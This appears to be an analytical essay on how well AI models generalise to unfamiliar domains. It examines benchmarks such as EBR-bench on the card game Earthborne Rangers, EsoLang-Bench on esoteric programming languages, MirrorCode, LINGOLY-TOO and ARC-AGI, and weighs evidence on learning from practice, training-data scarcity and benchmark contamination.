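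For each game, Verma and colleagues trained a small program by having it play against itself for a million steps. A language model then played 30 games against the program, which simulated 100 continuations before choosing each move. The model's prompt contained the rules, the state of the game and a list of valid moves. If the model chose an invalid move, it was prompted again, which avoids much of the problem with illegal moves that made models fail at chess. The opponents were strong but beatable, since better-trained versions of the same programs won 91% of their games against them.

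In the May 2025 results, the models fell into two groups. Llama 3.3, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won between 7% and 10% of their games. Among the reasoning models, o3-mini won 31%, DeepSeek-R1 33% and o1 36%. The margins of error are about 3 points for the first group and 5 or 6 for the second, so luck can't explain the difference.

Reasoning RL on mathematics and code appears to have carried over to these games, which no developer could have trained on, but the games that survived filtering suited mathematically trained models. Number games rose from 20% of the original thousand to 37% of the final set because they are easy to turn into working code, while combat games fell from 31% to 9%. Even Isolation, which Verma and colleagues class as a board game, has a mathematical solution. The first player guarantees a win by taking the middle square and then mirroring every move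 on the other side of the line. A model could have learned this strategy in training without ever seeing the rules of Isolation.

The games may also have favoured o1, which wrote them, but any advantage was small, since DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did nearly as well. A more serious limitation is that the reasoning models differ from the others in many ways, including how much they write before each move. Verma and colleagues did not compare a model before and after RL, so the fourfold gap is only a rough indication of transfer. Separate win rates for number games and combat games would help explain the gap. If reasoning models led by as much in combat games as in number games, practice at mathematics alone would be a poor explanation.

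### Ten playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers

None of these tests gives a model a chance to improve with practice. Epoch AI built EBR-bench to provide that chance. It uses the game Earthborne Rangers, in which a player explores a wilderness, deals with animals and obstacles, and pursues missions. Epoch AI chose the game because models are unlikely to have memorised something so obscure, and because it consists almost entirely of cards, so poor vision can't be the main reason for a poor score. The player also has to plan both when building a deck and then when using it turn by turn. The portion in the test covers five days of game time, has 21 objectives and takes an experienced player two to four hours.

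A model now plays this portion ten times. The first eight playthroughs are practice, and its score is the better of the last two. It can look up cards, read the rulebook and consult a map, but it has to discover the objectives for itself. It also keeps a folder of notes. A run is much too long to fit in the model's context window, so the software condenses the record several times in every playthrough, and details missing from the notes may be lost.

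At launch in July 2026, the models hardly learned. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported roughly flat scores over both 10 and 30 playthroughs, far below the 20 objectives of an experienced human player. However, Epoch AI guessed that the models would beat many newcomers, most of whom it expected to complete between 0 and 8 objectives on a first attempt. Newer models did modestly better than those of a year earlier, but were already better on the first playthrough.

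Much of the models' trouble came from fatigue, the game's version of damage. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty, so a careless player has fewer resources and less time. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue a round and gets about 15 rounds a day, while a random player takes 3.5 a round and gets about 5 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1 a round and got fewer than 8 rounds, because they pursued objectives without first dealing with whatever was attacking them.

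The models also practised badly. The best deck may be worth twice as many objectives as the worst, so the obvious use of a practice game is to try a different deck. Yet each model used the same one of 32 broad deck types in at least half of its practice games, and some used it in all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 tried only about a quarter as many types as the much older Opus 4.1. In its 30-playthrough runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes rushed through its last few practice games to get to the ones that counted.

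When Epoch AI gave the models an experienced player's advice, the models completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more, which suggests that the models could follow specific instructions but had trouble using general advice to play well.

Epoch AI took the July results as evidence that models "remain fairly limited by their training distributions". It thought focused training would probably improve their play and that developers hadn't prioritized it, which is close to the contingent view. The higher scores on first playthroughs are slight evidence against that view, because the models had improved at a game that developers had apparently ignored. But the improvement was small and the estimates were noisy, so GPT-5.2 may have been about as good as the later GPT-5.5.

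### Astra and the overpowered card

To measure human performance properly, Epoch AI then paid 15 recruits $30 an hour between mid-July and mid-August to play through nearly the same text interface as the models, for up to 60 hours each. Completing 10 objectives earned a 25% bonus for being "better than AI", and completing 15 doubled the bonus. Two recruits dropped out. The other 13 came from the personal and professional networks of the test's creators, and some already knew the game, so their median is a useful reference point but not an estimate for the general public. The best human score is a perfect 21.

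Within weeks, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Epoch AI began to see average scores above the human median and occasional scores equal to the best human's. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page listing the researcher's work, Astra achieved a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The card let it bypass much of the fatigue management and careful travel that the test was meant to measure. The best human player had used the same card. Earlier models had played it too, but none had recognized how powerful it was.

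Epoch AI removed the card from the game and all the reference material, then reran several other leading models and found no significant change in their scores. Astra's published score now also comes from a run without the card.

Banning the card was reasonable, but it has drawbacks. Finding a broken card is part of being good at a card game, and Astra was the first model to find this one. Changing a test after seeing who did well also weakens the claim that the researchers fixed the rules in advance. And the human players could use the card, so comparing their scores with those of newer models is now a little unfair to the models.

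### Whether OpenAI could have trained for it

Epoch AI published EBR-bench on 1 July 2026, and *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) dates the start of Astra's release to 3 September. Nine weeks is long enough to train a model on a board game. A developer would need a working version of the rules and a way to score each playthrough, and neither is a large project compared with the RL environments that developers buy. Epoch AI had also sent the rules and card texts to OpenAI's servers whenever it tested an OpenAI model. Targeted training might even produce the pattern of Astra's success, because a model that plays a game thousands of times, with rewards for high scores, is very likely to find the game's most overpowered card.

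Still, deliberate training seems unlikely. The game has little commercial value, and in July the test was new and its results interested mostly specialists. Final testing before release would also have taken up part of the nine weeks. Epoch AI doesn't distribute the game's copyrighted material, so a developer would have had to rebuild the game to improve one reported result.

Models were getting better at other long games over the same period. Ou and Chen (2026) report in *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* that models could barely beat Slay the Spire, a video game about building a deck of cards, only months earlier. The best now win over 90% of the time at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say this improvement took six months. Slay the Spire is popular and well documented, so a developer may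 have had some reason to train on it. But a general improvement at long card games would explain the progress in both games, whereas the targeting explanation requires a separate effort to train on Earthborne Rangers. Astra also did very well on ARC-AGI-3, although that test had been public for longer.

How early a model uses the card could indicate whether it had trained on the game. A model that had would probably build its deck around the card in the first playthrough, while one that discovered the card would usually need a few attempts. Epoch AI could also rename the cards and change some of their numbers, which would lower the scores of models that relied on memorised tactics but not of those that read the cards and planned. The ban on the card is already a partial check. Astra's score on Epoch AI's page comes from play without the card, and Epoch AI still describes leading models there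 as better on average than the median human, so the trick probably doesn't account for all of Astra's improvement.

Astra's result is therefore moderate evidence for the deep view. How strong it is depends on how well the model played without the card, since a perfect score that comes from one discovery shows less breadth than a good score that comes from five days of sound play.

### Learning measured apart from skill

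A high score after ten playthroughs can come from a strong start or from learning along the way. The first version of EBR-bench didn't separate the two well. Epoch AI hired auditors from Generality Labs, who focused on this weakness. They called the game "extremely well constructed" but thought the test drew out less learning than models were capable of. They found that models left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with anecdotes about past games where a strategy would have been more useful. The auditors suggested running models without notes, or without condensing the record, to see how much each contributed.

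Epoch AI judged that a run without notes and condensing would be impractical and shortened the practice instead. In a separate run, the model gets only two playthroughs and has to score as highly as it can at once. Then

learning score = best of the last two playthroughs out of ten − best of two with no practice

If a model completes 12 objectives both with and without practice, its learning score is 0. If another completes 5 without practice and 10 with it, its learning score is 5, although it is still the worse player. The first result would support the deep view, because the model played an unfamiliar game well without practice. The second would show that the model can make up for missing training by playing.

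Epoch AI rejected several of the auditors' other suggestions. It wouldn't force models to tidy their notes, warn them before the software condensed the record, or make every model use the same condensing method. It wanted to test models as customers would use them, and an agent that keeps bad notes in the test will also keep them at work. That is fair, but it means a learning score of zero can't show that a model is unable to learn. Epoch AI says the test probably doesn't reach the upper limit of what models can do. It tried 18 playthroughs per run because the auditors wanted models to have more practice, but the extra games made little difference, so it dropped them.

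As of the July audit, learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one experimental setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. Alongside the standard test, Epoch AI had begun to run models with the card allowed, and with up to four helper agents playing games at the same time, but it doesn't say which setting produced the gain of five.

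Newer models then made July's headline obsolete. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that two versions of Google's Gemini 4, called Neon and Carbon, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. This seems slightly at odds with Opus 5.5's earlier five-objective gain, unless that gain depended on its particular setting. Either way, models went from no measurable learning to learning nearly as much as humans in about five months.

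The comparison with people is rough because a person can't be made to forget the game and start again. Epoch AI instead compared each player's final two playthroughs with their first two. The players knew that the early games didn't count and may have spent them exploring, which would exaggerate how much they learned. Epoch AI read the players' transcripts and found that they had made an honest effort from the start. If some exaggeration remains, the gap between human and model learning is smaller than the one measured.

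These gains may come partly from a broader kind of targeting. Customers want agents that can work for hours, and such agents have to keep useful notes when their record is condensed. A developer can train a model to do this on software projects without considering board games. A supporter of the contingent view could say that learning from notes is just one more ability that developers have trained. But it would be odd to count it as a separate ability, because its whole value lies in tasks the model hasn't practised. If training on office work teaches a model to learn Earthborne Rangers by playing it, then developers no longer have to train skills one domain at a time.

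Some evidence suggests that the change isn't limited to one card game. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench*, which measures how agents improve during very long runs on practical tasks, found that learning speed had roughly doubled every three months across generations of leading models. Those tasks are closer to what developers train on, so they can't show how far the ability generalizes. The Earthborne Rangers results are more useful for that, at least until developers start optimizing for the game.

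## How models perform in rare programming languages and invented rule systems

If a model scores lower on an obscure card game than on chess, the result is hard to interpret because the games differ in more than familiarity. Programming languages allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can give a model the same problem in both Python and a language that was rare in its training data. But the rare language may also be harder in itself, and much of the argument over these tests is about whether that difficulty or the unfamiliarity matters more.

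### A Brainfuck program, step by step

People design esoteric programming languages as jokes, puzzles or experiments, usually with no practical use in mind. Urban Müller created Brainfuck in 1993 as a challenge to build the smallest possible compiler. The language has a tape of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and a pointer that marks the current cell. Its eight commands are single symbols. Two move the pointer left or right (`<` and `>`), two raise or lower the current cell's number by one (`+` and `-`), a comma reads one character of input and a full stop prints one. Square brackets repeat the commands between them until the current cell is 0.

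Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, printed one model's first attempt at a program that adds two numbers:

`,>,[<+>-]<.`

Given the input `5 7`, it should print 12. This is what happens instead:

- `,` reads the first character. Computers store characters as numbers, and the code for the digit 5 is 53, so the first cell now holds 53.
- `>,` moves right and reads the next character, which is the space between the two numbers. Its code is 32, so the second cell holds 32.
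- `[<+>-]` moves left, adds 1, moves right and subtracts 1, over and over until the second cell reaches 0. After 32 rounds the first cell holds 85.
- `<.` moves back to the first cell and prints the character whose code is 85, a capital U.

The paper lists a different output, apparently by mistake. The loop in the middle adds correctly, but it adds the character codes for a digit and a space. A working program has to skip the space, turn characters into numbers, handle minus signs and numbers with several digits, and convert the total back into digits one at a time, all of which takes one line in Python.

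### EsoLang-Bench

Sharma and Chopra's benchmark, first published in March 2026, has 80 problems in four tiers of 20. The easiest include printing a greeting, and the hardest include working out who survives when people in a circle are eliminated one by one. A model attempts every problem in five languages, and its program has to pass all six tests to count. Besides Brainfuck, the languages are:

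- Befunge-98, whose programs are grids of characters that the computer can read in four directions
- Whitespace, in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks have any meaning
- Unlambda, which has functions but no variables
- Shakespeare, whose programs are plays in which flattering adjectives raise a character's value and insults lower it

Outsiders can't count the programs that a model saw in training, so Sharma and Chopra counted the GitHub projects tagged with each language. In May 2026 there were 684,596 for Python, 2,028 for Brainfuck, 125 for Whitespace, 86 for Befunge-98, 25 for Unlambda and 11 for Shakespeare. Python had about 340 to 60,000 times as many as each of the others. Tagging is optional, so the true totals are higher, and a project tagged Brainfuck may be a tool for running the language that contains few Brainfuck programs. The counts are still good enough as a rough guide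 to scarcity. The five rare languages also have almost no commercial value, so AI developers are unlikely to have targeted them.

The paper reports results for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. Every prompt included documentation for the language. One setup added nothing else, and another added three solved examples. In the other three, an interpreter (software that runs a program) ran the model's answer, and the model could revise it up to five times. The model worked from the raw results in one of these setups, from a separate critic's comments in another, and through a sequence of planner, coder and critic in the third.

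GPT-5.4 had the best result in any language, solving 9 of 80 problems (11.2%) in Befunge-98 by working from the raw results. No model solved anything in Whitespace, or any problem above the easiest tier in any of the five languages. Solved examples raised scores by an average of 0.8 points, which could easily be chance, and the critic's comments helped no more than the raw results. In Python, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all of the same 80 problems, and Kimi and Qwen solved 79.

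Other accounts of the work give different figures. A workshop version of *EsoLang-Bench* compares the 0–11% with scores of 85–95% on HumanEval and MBPP, which contain different problems. The project's website, which like the current paper describes 80 problems, reports an overall score of 3.8% for the best model, compared with about 90% in Python. It also reports that training data is 5,000 to 100,000 times scarcer in the five languages than in Python, while another workshop version of *EsoLang-Bench* gives a range of 1,000 to 100,000 times. The current paper is the most useful source for the comparison because it compares scores on the same problems across languages and explains how the researchers estimated scarcity.

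### The same model as a coding agent

According to the website, current code generation relies on "training data memorization rather than genuine programming reasoning". By June, two of the same researchers had published results that make this hard to believe. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) ran six models as coding agents that could edit files, run programs any number of times and submit up to three answers to each problem. An agent worked through all 80 problems in one session and could reuse what it had built. The team left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

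The table gives the number of problems, out of 80, that GPT-5.4 solved in each setting.

| Setting | Brainfuck | Befunge-98 | Whitespace | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation only | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Three solved examples | 2 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Up to five revisions from raw results | 5 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Coding agent | 79 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The model is the same in every row, so new training can't explain the jump. Claude Opus 4.6, run as an agent, also averaged 86.9% across the four languages. The low scores were mostly due to how the models were prompted and set up.

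The strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck instead of writing it by hand, a technique called metaprogramming, although nothing in their instructions suggested it. Someone writing Brainfuck by hand has to remember which cell holds the running total and where the pointer is. In Python, the agent can name that cell and write a function that produces the correct commands to move the pointer. Opus 4.6 first tried to add two integers with a handwritten program of 1,884 characters, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-character output passed every test.

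When the researchers banned generators, GPT-5.4's Brainfuck score fell from 79 to 29 and Opus's from 64 to 27. GPT-5.4's 29 was still nearly six times its score with five revisions, so much of the improvement came from being able to test freely over a long session, and the rest from generators. The generators didn't have to be in Python, since GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems with generators in JavaScript and 79 with generators in Rust.

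Written advice to use a generator helped weaker agents little, but a small library of working Python functions for building one helped two of them a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems unaided, 12 with the advice and 64 with the library. GPT-5.4 mini solved 5, 8 and 53, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never solved more than 7. The library contained no solutions to the problems, so Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could evidently solve them once someone else had built the tools.

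A supporter of the contingent view could reply that the agents just turned an unfamiliar task into Python, which developers train models on very heavily. That is partly right, but to write a working generator, an agent has to understand the target language's rules precisely, and probably no developer has paid for practice at this in Befunge-98. The result shows that trained coding skill extends a long way within programming, but not that it extends to tasks an agent can't test by running a program.

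The leading agents' advantage grew in the esoteric languages, whereas the contingent view predicts that it should shrink where nobody has paid for training. The six agents' scores spanned 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real bugs, and 88.4 points in the esoteric languages. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, scored 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 11.3% in the esoteric languages. This gap fits the suspicion that some developers of open-weight models train more narrowly for popular tests.

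The size of the gap is less reliable than its direction. An agent that builds one good generator can use it on dozens of problems, so a small difference in ability can produce a very large difference in score. The agents also ran in different harnesses, although GPT-5.4 and Opus did about as well when the team ran them in Kimi's. The model identifier listed for Kimi K2.5 is "kimi-k2-thinking", so the run may have used an earlier model.

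### Separating scarcity from difficulty

Brainfuck is rarer than Python and much harder to write. A low score could come from weak reasoning, unfamiliar syntax, symbols that fit poorly with a model's tokens, or a language that is too hard for almost anyone. The agents' success makes weak reasoning an unlikely explanation for GPT-5.4's poor results without tools, but the other three remain possible.

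Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and an unusual string of symbols may split into awkward tokens. Sharma and Chopra checked this for Whitespace. Modern models have separate tokens for a space, a tab and a line break, and they could reproduce a correct Whitespace program exactly. But copying a program is easier than writing one, so the check rules out only the crudest version of the problem. A better check would replace Brainfuck's eight symbols with eight common words and keep the rules the same. A sharp rise in scores would show that the notation had been lowering them.

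Models also failed the Whitespace problems because they added visible characters, such as an English introduction or code block markers, when told to output only spaces, tabs and line breaks. Any visible character made the answer fail. GPT-5.4 solved all 80 problems once it could write files and test them, so its earlier score of zero is very weak evidence about whether it could work out the language.

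Scarcity doesn't explain the ranking of the languages very well either. Models did best in Befunge-98 and worst in Whitespace. Sharma and Chopra group Befunge-98 with the less scarce languages and Whitespace with the scarcest, but by their own count Whitespace has more projects (125) than Befunge-98 (86). This suggests that the form of a language matters too, though five languages and such rough counts aren't enough to refute the scarcity explanation.

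Sharma and Chopra argue that difficulty isn't the main cause of single-figure scores, because AI has succeeded at olympiad mathematics and open research problems. But the tasks are difficult in different ways. A model can be good at finding the idea that solves an olympiad problem and still fail to add two numbers in Brainfuck, where one slip among thousands of symbols ruins the program.

EsoLang-Bench has no human baseline. One of its creators wrote working solutions to most of the problems using the documentation that the models received, which shows that the tasks are possible. But that person could test each solution with an interpreter, so the fairer comparison is with the coding agents. A proper baseline would require recruiting programmers who didn't know the languages and giving half of them an interpreter. If those without one also failed nearly every problem, the models' low scores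 in March would look much less remarkable.

Rare languages with a conventional design test how models cope with scarce public code, without most of the difficulty of an unusual design. *CangjieBench* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 248 problems translated by hand into Cangjie, a general-purpose language with little public code. MySQL and Oracle SQL allow an even closer comparison because the two database languages are mostly interchangeable, but the practice site LeetCode has 15 times fewer published solutions for Oracle. HackerNoon's *Comparing LLMs Coding Abilities Across Programming Languages* describes one programmer's test on 321 of the site's database problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.5% in MySQL and 76.3% in Oracle SQL, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 86.6% and 67.9%.

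Scarcity is a plausible cause of those drops, since the two languages are about equally hard. Models may also have memorised MySQL answers, because most of the problems were older than the models. The drops of 11 and 19 points are far smaller than the 89-point gap between Python and the best result in EsoLang-Bench. The esoteric languages are even scarcer, which explains some of the difference, but their design probably explains much of it.

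Solved examples also seem to help more when a rare language resembles a common one. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* tested models in four other languages, including Pyth, which derives from Python. According to Sharma and Chopra, examples raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%, compared with a gain of 0.8 points in EsoLang-Bench.

The cleanest experiment would use newly invented languages. Researchers could write one new set of rules in two notations, one with Python-like words and one with Brainfuck-like symbols. No model would have seen either, so a gap between the two scores would measure the difficulty of the notation. They could then train copies of an open model on 100, 10,000 or a million programs in one notation and see how much each increase in training data helped. Sharma and Chopra accept that they would need a controlled experiment like this to prove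 that scarcity causes the low scores. They also plan to test models privately on a changing set of little-known or newly created languages.

### MirrorCode in common and rare languages

Epoch AI's evidence on rare languages comes from *MirrorCode*, a benchmark it developed with METR that uses much larger programs. A model has to recreate an existing program without seeing its source code or using the internet. It can run the original with any input and see the output, and it has the documentation and some example tests. Its version must match the original's output exactly on every test, including hidden ones. The hidden tests, about a third of the total on average, stop a model from simply storing the right answers in a table.

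The benchmark has 25 programs, from small Unix utilities to cryptography and bioinformatics tools, and models write in whichever of six languages the task requires. One of the programs, gotree, has about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251, but even the best attempts failed one of the 2,001 tests, so they didn't strictly count as solved. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that when the benchmark appeared in June 2026, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%. No model solved any of the largest tasks.

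Epoch AI's public MirrorCode leaderboard now uses 15 medium and large programs, each in a mainstream language (usually Go) and in Ada, which is rarer. A model gets three attempts at each version, with up to seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt. In August, Epoch AI wrote that models do "nearly as well" on MirrorCode in rare languages as in common ones.

If models could program only by recalling code they had seen, they should do much worse in Ada. The same comparison also weakens the worry that models have probably seen MirrorCode's original programs in pretraining. A model that was reproducing gotree's Go source code from memory would do much better when writing in Go. It might still have memorised how the program was organised, which would help in any language. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised,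 and failed to rebuild some they did show signs of having memorised.

Epoch AI's statement doesn't include scores for each language, and "nearly as well" could mean a gap of several points. Ada is also not very far from what models are trained on. It has been in use for decades, has plenty of textbooks, and shares variables, functions and loops with the languages most common in training. Over a run of several days, an agent can also correct its mistakes in Ada by reading the compiler's error messages, so the final score may not reflect many of its early mistakes. Researchers could measure these difficulties by counting failed compilations, or by comparing the tokens a model uses to write the same program in Go and in Ada.

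The results of MirrorCode and EsoLang-Bench conflict less than their headlines suggest. With tools and enough time, strong models do well in both Ada and Brainfuck, but without tools they do badly in Brainfuck. Neither benchmark shows how they would do in Ada without tools. A good score would suggest that Brainfuck's design is the main reason models do badly in it, while a poor score would suggest that agents do well in rare languages mainly because they can keep testing until the program works.

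### Puzzles in disguised languages

Researchers can run a similar experiment with human languages by disguising the words of a puzzle while keeping its logic intact. *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. A typical problem gives some phrases in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and asks the solver to work out the grammar and translate more. Pupils don't need to know the language, but a model may already know it, and could then answer a puzzle about Welsh, for example, by translating from Welsh.

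One of the problems uses the Turkish suffix for "without", whose vowel depends on the last vowel before it. After e or i the suffix is -siz, and after o or u it is -suz. So *ev* (house) becomes *evsiz* (homeless), and *tuz* (salt) becomes *tuzsuz* (without salt). Suppose a disguise swaps e with o and i with u, and changes v to p, t to g, s to d and z to l. Then *ev* and *evsiz* become *op* and *opdul*, while *tuz* and *tuzsuz* become *gil* and *gildil*. The rule is the same, since o still goes with u, and i with i. But a model that knows Turkish can no longer recall the answer and has to find the pattern in the examples.

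Carelessly swapping letters to disguise a puzzle can hide the pattern solvers need to find. Turkish, for example, groups its vowels by how the mouth forms them, with e and i in one pair and o and u in another. Swapping e with o but leaving i and u alone would break up these pairs and make the pattern look arbitrary. Experts therefore wrote separate rules for each problem, and two medallists from the international olympiad checked a sample. With up to six disguises for each problem, the benchmark has 6,995 small questions.

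The best models scored about 0.59 out of 1 on the original problems, and the best score on the disguised versions was GPT-5's 0.48. Memory clearly helped on the originals. When Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to solve the problems, GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions correctly, but only 2% of the disguised ones. Scores also dropped on disguised versions of problems from the 2025 competition, which were unpublished at the time, so having seen the puzzles before doesn't fully explain the drop.

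Still, disguising the puzzles left about four-fifths of the score intact, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models mostly recall answers. Some of the loss may also be unrelated to memory. Khouja and colleagues gave 172 people either an original puzzle or a disguised one, and the disguise lowered performance by 5.7%. The test used six of the easier problems, so the result isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's 11-point loss, but it suggests that strange spelling itself makes puzzles harder. The effect may be larger for models if the invented words also split into awkward tokens.

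More reasoning helped on the disguised puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.44 with extended thinking and 0.30 without it, and o3-mini scored 0.31 at its high setting and 0.13 at its low one. GPT-5 scored 0.81 on the easiest level and about 0.31 on the hardest. These models are now old, so their absolute scores are a poor guide to how current ones would perform. The method will stay useful longer, because the experts' rules can produce thousands of disguises and a test needs only a few at a time. However, developers can still train on olympiad puzzles in general.

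### Problems generated afresh

The same limitation is clearer in tests whose problems are generated by an algorithm. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 101 models on 44 kinds of task, from sorting lists to Sudoku. A generator picks each problem's size and contents at random, and a program computes the correct answer. The researchers estimate that most of the tasks have more than 10^15 possible problems. If a model had trained on 10^12 of a task's problems, the chance that a newly generated one was among them would be about one in a thousand, which nearly rules out contamination by exact copies.

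BeyondBench also reduces the size of a problem until the answer should fit within the model's token limit. This avoids a common cause of false failures, in which a model uses the right method but runs out of tokens before it finishes the answer. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from peg to peg, n disks take 2^n − 1 moves. Eight disks need 255 moves, or about 3,060 tokens at 12 tokens a move, and each further disk roughly doubles the total.

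On the ten hardest kinds of task, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56.2%, Qwen2.5-72B 33.4% and Llama 3.3 70B 27.2%. Removing access to tools also lowered overall accuracy, by about 17% for GPT-5 and 44% for the much smaller GPT-5 nano.

BeyondBench is meant to measure whether models have learned general strategies, which Srivastava and colleagues count as genuine learning even if it comes from practice on similar problems. But it doesn't test a neglected domain, because it includes Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi, which are among the most familiar puzzles in computing, and its generators are public.

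*AlgoBench* (2026) only includes a generated problem if it needs a different algorithm from its source, or at least one whose running time grows at a different rate as the input gets larger. For example, the standard method for finding the shortest route through a road network can fail if some roads have negative lengths. A model that recognises the problem and gives the standard solution can therefore get it wrong. The benchmark has 598 such variants, each with a reference solution and a slow but reliable program for checking answers. However, they are still programming problems, which models have been trained on heavily.

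## How fast a publicised domain becomes a target

Once a domain is publicised, developers have a reason to train on it, so it may not stay neglected for long. The best-documented case is ARC-AGI, a series of three tests that Chollet began in 2019 to measure how well systems handle tasks their developers did not prepare them for. ARC Prize, a non-profit he co-founded, now runs the series and offers large cash prizes. Leading AI systems took about five years to do well on the first test, about a year on the second and about five months on the third.

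### ARC-AGI-1 and o3

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, none larger than 30 × 30 cells. One rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for instance by filling in each closed shape. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid, which takes a person about 30 seconds. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe the series as a measure of "few-shot generalization on novel tasks", or the ability to learn an unfamiliar task from a few examples.

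For years after the ARC-AGI puzzles were publicised, language models improved little on them. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). A program written for the puzzles had already scored higher in 2020. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report on the third test, describes a contest that year with $20,000 in prizes and 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute force, searching through combinations of hand-written operations.

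In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute. OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it could not tell how much the training had helped.

OpenAI said it had not trained the version of o3 it released the following April directly on ARC-AGI, although its training data probably included some of the puzzles from the web. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that this version scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. The drop from the preview's 75.7% doesn't measure the effect of training on the 300 puzzles, because the released o3 was a different model, used less compute and had extra tuning for chat. But 53% is 48 points above GPT-4o's score, so if OpenAI's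 account is right, about two-thirds of the rise from GPT-4o to the preview didn't depend on deliberate training on ARC puzzles.

### ARC-AGI-2 and the colour codes

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. It kept the format but used rules with more steps, so people needed about five minutes a puzzle. The released o3 scored under 3%. By December, according to ARC Prize (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% by itself and 54% in a harness from the company Poetiq that had the model repeatedly check and revise its answers. The Decoder described the first two ARC-AGI tests as effectively saturated by March 2026, largely because of harnesses like this.

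ARC Prize found signs that models already knew the material. Its prompt presents each grid as rows of digits and mentions neither ARC nor colours. On ARC's website, 3 is green and 6 is magenta. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Target is Green (3)" in its reasoning and correctly called 6 magenta. It could not have worked out the colours from the digits, so it must have recognised the format from its training data. ARC Prize concluded that models were overfitting to both tests, "either incidentally or intentionally, we cannot tell".

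This proves that the model had seen the benchmark's colour key, but it is weak evidence that Google deliberately trained for the benchmark. The key appears in public code, so a model could have learned it in pretraining without anyone at Google intending it. Knowing that 3 is green also doesn't help much with finding a task's rule, and ARC Prize says it doesn't know how many points the overfitting added to the score.

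*ARC-AGI-3* describes a more worrying possibility. A developer could have a model invent and solve puzzles in the same style, train it on the reasoning behind the solutions that a program confirms, and repeat. After millions of puzzles, few rules in the hidden set would differ much from ones the model had practised. The technical report gives no direct evidence that a leading developer did this, but it says that the winners of the 2025 contest, a team from NVIDIA, trained a small model on synthetic puzzles, so the general approach was in use. In 2025 OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI all reported ARC-AGI scores in their model cards, so the domain no longer counts as neglected.

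### Games without instructions

ARC Prize decided that its hidden tasks had become too similar to its public ones, so it changed the format and how it divided the tasks. ARC-AGI-3 has 135 small video games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. In the game ls20, for example, the player has to discover that a symbol must reach a matching object and change along the way.

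The designers used no letters, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go", and tried to avoid resemblances to existing games. They also considered two of their own games probably too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are semi-private, and ARC Prize uses them to test commercial models through their providers' interfaces. The last 55 are private and are used for the contest, where entries run offline. The public games are easier than the hidden ones, which rely mostly on different mechanics. The hidden games outnumber the public ones by more than four to one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one.

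A model's score depends on how many actions it needs. For each level that it completes,

level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median among people who completed the level on their first play. A cap stops a lucky shortcut from scoring much more than 100%. If people need 10 actions and the model needs 20, it scores 25% for the level. At 50 actions it scores 4%, and ARC Prize stops the run there to save money. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a model that completes the first three as efficiently as people and fails the rest gets (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15, or 40%.

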